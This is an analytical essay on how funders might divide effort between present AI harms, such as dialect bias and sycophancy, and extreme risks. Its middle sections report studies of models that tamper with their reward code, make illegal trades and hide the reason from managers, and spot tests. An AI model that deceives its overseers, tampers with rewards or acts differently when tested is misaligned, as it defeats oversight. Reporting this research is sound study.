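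This is a strong argument against anyone responsible for the harm, including a company that sells a biased product or a government that uses one. It is weaker against a foundation or a university researcher who did not contribute to the harm. They may have general duties to oppose injustice, but these leave them more freedom to choose which problem to work on.

People in danger from a future system may also have claims of justice. The neighbours of a chemical plant with faulty valves can demand repairs before anything explodes, and if a company knowingly builds an AI that it can't control, the people it endangers can complain now. The stronger the evidence that the danger is more than speculative, the less reasonable it is to tell those people that their claim must wait for a disaster.

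### How 272 experts ranked the risks

The largest recent attempt to compare these dangers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. From a list of 24 risks, the experts rated those in which they claimed expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this once assuming that nobody would add AI-specific safeguards, and once assuming that governments and organisations would make practical, cost-effective efforts.

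These were the five most severe risks without new safeguards:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI with dangerous capabilities** | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| **Competition between developers or states** | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| **Centralisation of power** | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
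| **False or misleading information** | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The differences in average severity are too small to mean much. The chances of catastrophe differ more, but a catastrophe here means at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy, so none of these figures is an estimate of the chance of extinction. Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without new safeguards, and all 24 had at least a 5 percent chance even with them.

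The study divides discrimination into unfair treatment and unequal performance, and the second category would include the face classifiers' errors. Neither was among the five most severe risks or the five that experts most often named as a top concern, but some experts expected serious harm from discrimination. One doubted that practical safeguards could keep the cost of biased decisions below $20 billion a year, and five years at that rate would reach the financial threshold for a catastrophe.

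Harm to users also falls into several categories. "Overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence on a chatbot, ranked 20th for severity but eighth among the experts' top concerns. The researchers suggest that the severity scale may have missed something that worried people. It covered ten areas of harm, including property and the environment, but none specifically for mental health. Experts also rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise, so the group of raters differed for each risk, whereas all of them chose their top concerns from the full list. False information, which reached the top five, can also harm users, as happened on a small scale to Moffatt with Air Canada.

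The scoring also hides a difference that matters a great deal to the expected-value argument. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the average weights each level from 1 to 5 by its probability. One expert gave discrimination a 70 percent chance of substantial harm (level 3) and a 30 percent chance of severe harm (level 4), which comes to 3.3. An invented risk with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe can get the same score:

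| Level of harm | Discrimination, according to one expert | Invented risk |
|---|---|---|
| **1, negligible** | 0% | 10% |
| **2, minor** | 0% | 20% |
| **3, substantial** | 70% | 25% |
| **4, severe** | 30% | 20% |
| **5, catastrophic** | 0% | 25% |
| **Average severity** | 3.3 | 3.3 |

For deaths, level 3 means between 1 and 99, and level 5 means more than a million. But in an average of the levels, the gap from 3 to 5 counts as only twice the gap from 3 to 4. Someone who wants to minimise expected deaths should therefore look at the probability of each level rather than the average.

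Those probabilities also have weaknesses. The experts specialised in AI risks and had no particular record of accurate forecasting, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do. Some had volunteered for the survey, and volunteers may be unusually worried about AI risk. The numbers are better evidence of what concerned specialists believe than of how likely such disasters are.

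### From ranking risks to choosing projects

The Delphi researchers did not ask which safeguards would work or how much they would cost, and they acknowledge that their ranking reflects only perceived danger. A funder needs to know how much her grant would reduce a risk. Suppose, in another invented example, that one risk has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and another has a 6 percent chance. A project on the first would lower its chance by 0.01 percentage points, and a project on the second that costs the same would lower its chance by 0.1 points. If the catastrophes would be equally bad, the second project would reduce expected harm by ten times as much, although it addresses the smaller risk.

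A large drop in the estimates with practical safeguards doesn't show that a risk is easy to reduce. The estimated chance of a catastrophe from competition fell by about 10 percentage points, but that figure covers everything governments and organisations might reasonably do, and the experts may have imagined different measures. The larger risks also had further to fall.

Some of the highest-ranked risks may not need much research. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the same team, suggests competition policy, labour protections and international coordination for problems that safeguards on models can't solve. If two companies are racing and each already knows which tests it should run, another paper on testing may help less than a rule that makes both stop and run them.

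## Research that serves both aims, and how to divide the rest

Funders can partly avoid choosing between present harms and extreme risks by supporting projects that reduce both. Flattery is a good test case, because it already harms chatbot users and may be related to worse behaviour. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats sycophancy as a form of reward hacking. A chatbot can earn a high score by agreeing with people, and a stronger system might earn one by hiding a failure. If the two problems are related, a company that made its chatbot less flattering would also have made some progress on preventing deception.

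### From flattery to deception

A common cause doesn't guarantee a common cure. For a fix to carry over from flattery in chatbots to deception in stronger systems, several things would have to be true:

- The fix makes the model less ready to mislead people, and doesn't merely remove its compliments.
- It works on tasks unlike the training examples, such as trading shares or editing code.
- It works when the model has reason to think that nobody is checking.
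- It works when the trainers can't easily judge the answer, as when a system reports that it has repaired a million lines of code. This is the 2016 agenda's problem of scalable oversight.

Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, point out that a model can flatter people without having a lasting goal or hiding anything. Deception involves concealment, and scheming involves both concealment and a goal that persists across situations. Training that makes agreement less rewarding might leave such a goal unchanged.

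Carson Denison and colleagues tested part of this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks where it could cheat, beginning with flattery, then gave it a chance to rewrite the code that calculated its reward. Training the model not to cheat on the early tasks made this tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

A more recent paper, *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tests transfer to a very different task, though it starts from honesty in general and not from flattery. The researchers put language models in charge of a simulated investment portfolio and gave them a public recommendation to hold a share and a secret tip about a coming merger. Nobody told the models to trade on the tip or to lie about it. The researchers recorded whether the models made the illegal trade, whether their report concealed the reason, and whether they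 kept concealing it when a manager asked them directly. They tested single agents and teams of three, using seven models, four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure.

They then trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading. The results for teams, as a share of all runs, were as follows:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Traded on the tip** | 68% | 37% |
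| **Hid the reason in the report** | 62% | 32% |
| **Kept up the story under questioning** | 62% | 30% |

This is real transfer, but most of it came from models becoming much less likely to make illegal trades. They became only slightly more honest about the illegal trades they did make. Teams that traded on the tip hid the reason about 91 percent of the time before training (62 out of 68) and about 86 percent of the time afterward (32 out of 37). Some of the training examples also taught models to admit earlier dishonesty when asked, which is close to what the manager's question tested.

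Onyame and colleagues got a larger effect with a second method, in which a small model trained for honesty guided a larger one through the larger model's own answers. In teams that had ethical instructions but believed their firm's survival was at stake, persistent deception fell from 80 to 3 percent. The result gives some hope that weaker systems can help keep stronger ones honest. But the largest models tested had 70 billion parameters and were well behind the best systems of 2026. The researchers could also check every answer because they had designed the situation.

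A model can also improve on such tests for the wrong reason. Baek and colleagues suspect that some apparent scheming is really flattery, with models misbehaving because they sense that researchers hope to find misbehaviour. Even when told that they were dealing with real users, the models identified between 15 and 55 percent of conversations as tests. When the researchers examined one model's internal activity, they couldn't distinguish flattery from scheming. If they are right, training against flattery could improve a model's score on a test for scheming without making it less likely to scheme.

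Research tools, more than particular fixes, may offer the strongest case for overlap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, social bias, deception and power seeking. For every failure, the best method also worked on a test the agents had not seen and on a model at least 1.8 times as large. The same search procedure produced remedies for both a typical ethics problem and a typical safety problem.

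The remedies differed between failures. The agents mostly reduced sycophancy by training a model on non-flattering answers it had written itself (98 percent of methods), and power seeking by having the model learn from pairs of better and worse responses (95 percent). The main experiments tested each remedy only on the failure it was meant for, but Chen and colleagues warn that reducing one failure can make another worse. When they used the agents to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they worked on all ten failures together and rejected any change that significantly worsened one.

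A company also cannot use a test for one kind of failure as a substitute for a test for the other. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), several retrained models got worse by similar amounts on tests of gender bias, toxic language and truthfulness, but differed clearly in how much they misbehaved when acting as agents.

### How present harms could lead to extreme ones

Work on a present harm could reduce extreme risk if the harm makes a catastrophe more likely, even if work on the two problems shares no techniques. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) examines ways this might happen, using Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one, but need not be a catastrophe itself. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it might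 push them to use nuclear or biological weapons.

One of their routes begins with social media and ends with a pandemic:

1. Companies use AI to choose what people see, and tune it to keep their attention.
2. Angry and misleading material holds attention well, so people see more of it.
3. People trust public institutions less, and politicians find it harder to compromise.
4. In a pandemic, fewer people accept quarantine or vaccination, and governments respond badly.
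5. A disease that humanity might have contained becomes an existential catastrophe.

False claims about vaccines spread widely online during the COVID-19 pandemic, which gives the fourth step some support. The fifth step is the weakest. A poor response to a pandemic can kill many people without bringing humanity near extinction, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate how much the earlier steps raise that risk. They present the whole route as a hypothesis. They also set aside most of AI's benefits, so their account can't show whether AI raises or lowers the danger from pandemics overall. AI might, for example, help scientists develop a vaccine sooner.

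They describe other ways in which present AI makes some further disaster more likely. Rivalry over AI could bring nuclear powers closer to war, or lead developers to neglect safety as they build more advanced systems. Surveillance could entrench a repressive government.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes that present harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe is usually pictured as one decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. On her accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems instead each do limited damage to a different part of society. The damage spreads through the connections between economies, governments and armed forces, and each disruption makes the others worse. Society gradually loses its ability to repair itself, until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

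She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and fake videos have made people distrust what they see. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments can't restore order because so few people believe them, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

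Each event in the story is plausible enough, but the claim that humanity could never recover is much harder to support. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. A collapse could spread through those connections, but that doesn't explain why the survivors could never rebuild. COVID-19 is also a weak example, because most economies recovered from it.

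Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. She suggests locating them with computer simulations and a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data. That seems sensible, but until somebody does it, funders can't tell which present harm, if any, is bringing society closest to collapse.

Even if both accounts are right, they support only some of the work on present harms. They give people who worry about extinction a reason to care about disinformation, surveillance and cybersecurity. Discriminatory profiling appears in Kasirzadeh's story, but she notes that not every social risk has existential implications. None of the causal links that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw concerns discrimination. The patients whom a hospital's algorithm passed over deserve better software even if their treatment doesn't make civilisation more fragile.

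### Where the aims separate, and where they conflict

Much useful work serves only one aim. To audit hiring software, a researcher might submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. To test whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, she would need microbiologists, a secure laboratory and a way to measure what the novice could do without the model. Neither project provides much data for the other. The hiring audit does the most good if she publishes the details, but publishing the details of the biological test could help an attacker.

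The aims can also conflict when a safety measure harms some of the people who use a system. The best-documented example involves speakers of African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, which found that models produced comparatively positive stereotypes when a text mentioned African Americans, but negative judgements when only the dialect suggested the speaker's race. This gap was especially large in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

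Training on human feedback is one of the main methods of alignment. In this case it seems to have taught models to talk politely about Black people without changing how they judged Black speakers. The training may therefore have hidden the harm instead of removing it, because an auditor who only asked the models about race would have seen an improvement.

Other safety measures disadvantage the same speakers. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from training data, and that the dialect makes up 0.007 to 0.18 percent of the documents in major collections. It also cites a finding that reward models, which score answers during training, are on average 4 percent less accurate on text in the dialect and often prefer other text.

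GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models now, but researchers were still finding this kind of bias in 2026, as in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), whose title states its main result. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tries to reduce the bias through activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Baek and colleagues used steering to study scheming, so this is another case where the two aims can use the same tool but need different fixes.

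An invented example shows how a company could make the problem worse by accident. Suppose it has a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, and tightens it to catch more of them:

| Harmless messages that the filter blocks | Old setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| **In mainstream English (95% of messages)** | 1% | 2% |
| **In African American English (5% of messages)** | 2% | 6% |
| **All messages** | 1.05% | 2.2% |

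If the safety team looks only at the last row, it may decide that stopping more attacks justifies the extra errors. It wouldn't notice that the filter now blocks one in 17 harmless messages from some users. The team can partly resolve this conflict by testing the filter on different dialects before release and improving it where it does badly. But that takes time from the people trying to prevent an attack, so they still have to decide how much each aim is worth.

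### Agreements between people who still disagree

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the two sides reach an incompletely theorised agreement, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for agreeing on what to do without agreeing on why. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggest that the two sides might cooperate on policies such as algorithm audits and bans on military uses of AI.

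But such an agreement may last only while the policy remains vague. Suppose both sides support a law that requires companies to let outsiders audit their models. Each side's reasons for supporting the law will matter again when somebody has to decide whether the auditors will look for unequal error rates or for help with pathogens, and how many of each kind of auditor to hire. Sætra and Danaher themselves think there may be only a slim chance of a truce with the strongest critics. One of those critics, Emily Bender, has said that people who focus on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms.

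Sætra and Danaher propose separating the question of how likely and serious a risk is from the question of what happens politically when people talk about it, including who gains influence. People often argue about both at once. With the questions separated, somebody could accept that an AI takeover is possible while objecting to how company executives use the idea.

For the first question, they recommend ordinary risk management. They chart each risk by likelihood and impact, with human extinction as unlikely but extremely serious, and discrimination as almost certain but less serious overall. An organisation can respond to a risk by tolerating it, reducing it, transferring it to someone else or stopping the activity that causes it. They compare this to a chemical company where one executive worries about spills and another about whether the business has a future, and where a competent board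 would plan for both.

Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that some critics would reject the separation itself. These critics would say that choosing which risks to put on the chart is already a political act, because it gives attention and authority to the people who study those risks. The comparison with a company is also weak because a board controls one budget and can order both executives to cooperate, while nobody has that authority over foundations, universities and rival companies in several countries.

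The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) avoids a single ranking. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argued in 2019 that near-term and long-term concerns are connected, was one of the project's two leaders. The report sorts situations by urgency and by potential consequences. Urgency depends on whether harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how much time remains to intervene. Consequences depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. Each combination has its own priority:

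| | Limited consequences that people can correct | Widespread consequences that are hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Respond quickly and contain the harm | Test before release and keep ways to intervene |
| **Less urgent** | Manage routinely and review from time to time | Monitor for a long time and adjust early |

This is probably the most practical of the three proposals, because it matches different problems with different kinds of work and lets people move a problem as evidence changes. But the report sets no numerical thresholds, so people who already disagree can put the same problem in different cells. The hospital algorithm, for example, was urgent because it was doing harm every day, but its consequences look limited if one considers a single hospital that can replace its software, and widespread if one considers all the hospitals that used such tools. The table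 also doesn't show how to divide money or staff between its four cells.

### Dividing 100 units of effort

Even someone who cares more about extreme risks may have a reason to spend something on present harms, because each extra researcher on a problem tends to achieve less. Suppose that a society has 100 units of effort to divide, and puts x units into present harms and the rest into extreme risks. The benefits, in some common unit, are:

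Benefit from work on present harms = √x

Benefit from work on extreme risks = 2√(100 − x)

The square roots represent diminishing returns, since four times the effort gives only twice the benefit. The 2 means that the same amount of effort would do twice as much good if it went to extreme risks. It might seem to follow that extreme risks should get everything, but that isn't the best division:

| Units for present harms | Units for extreme risks | Benefit from the first | Benefit from the second | Total |
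|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 100 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| **20** | 80 | 4.5 | 17.9 | 22.4 |
| **50** | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| **100** | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The total benefit is highest when one more unit would do equal good in either area. An extra unit adds about 1/(2√x) to the benefit for present harms and 1/√(100 − x) to the benefit for extreme risks. These are equal when √(100 − x) = 2√x, so 100 − x = 4x, and the best split is 20 units for present harms and 80 for extreme risks. An even split gives only about 5 percent less benefit, so in this example people who disagree moderately about priorities lose little by compromising.

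The two sides have more to lose if they disagree by a large factor. If the benefit of each kind of work grows with the square root of its resources, the best shares are proportional to the squares of the weights given to each kind. If work on extreme risks were worth 10 times as much, present harms would get about a hundredth of the resources. If it were worth 1,000 times as much, they would get about a millionth. Anyone who counts future lives as Bostrom does could easily arrive at a ratio that large, so diminishing returns aren't enough to justify a substantial share for work on present harms.

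The calculation also applies to the whole field, not to each funder. If others have already put 30 units into present harms and 50 into extreme risks, a foundation with the last 20 units should give them all to extreme risks, even though the best overall division includes both. If others had instead put 10 units into present harms and 70 into extreme risks, the foundation should divide its 20 units equally.

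Returns may not diminish from the start, either. A team too small to get hospital records may achieve nothing. If work on present harms produced no benefit until it had more than 64 units, the best choice in this example would be to give everything to work on extreme risks.

The 20 to 80 split also gives a simple test for projects that serve both aims. At that split, one more unit of specialised work adds about 0.11 to the total, whichever aim it serves. A shared project that costs one unit is therefore worth funding whenever its effectiveness on the two aims, each measured as a fraction of a specialised project's, adds up to more than 1. For example, a shared project that is 0.7 times as effective against present harms and 0.5 times as effective against extreme risks does 20 percent more good than either specialised project.

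One of the fractions can be negative. If the tightened weapons filter is as good as any other project on extreme risks (1.0) but does some harm to speakers of African American English (−0.1), the total is 0.9, and another project would be a better use of the money.

The test only works at the best split. With 50 units on each side, an extra unit does twice as much good against extreme risks as against present harms. The shared project is then worth only 0.85 of a specialised project on extreme risks, because its 0.7 counts for half. The test also assumes that:

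- people can measure both kinds of benefit on one scale
- the benefits simply add up, so progress on one aim doesn't change the value of work on the other
- the project is small compared with the whole budget
- money and researchers can move freely between the fields

The first assumption is the least realistic, since the two sides disagree about it. Still, a shared project can pass the test without doing both jobs perfectly. If research on honesty in chatbots is 0.8 times as good for users as the best specialised work, it passes if it is more than 0.2 times as good against extreme risks. Nobody has measured that second number. Onyame and colleagues roughly halved insider trading in a simulation, but there is no accepted way to convert that result into a reduction in the chance of catastrophe.
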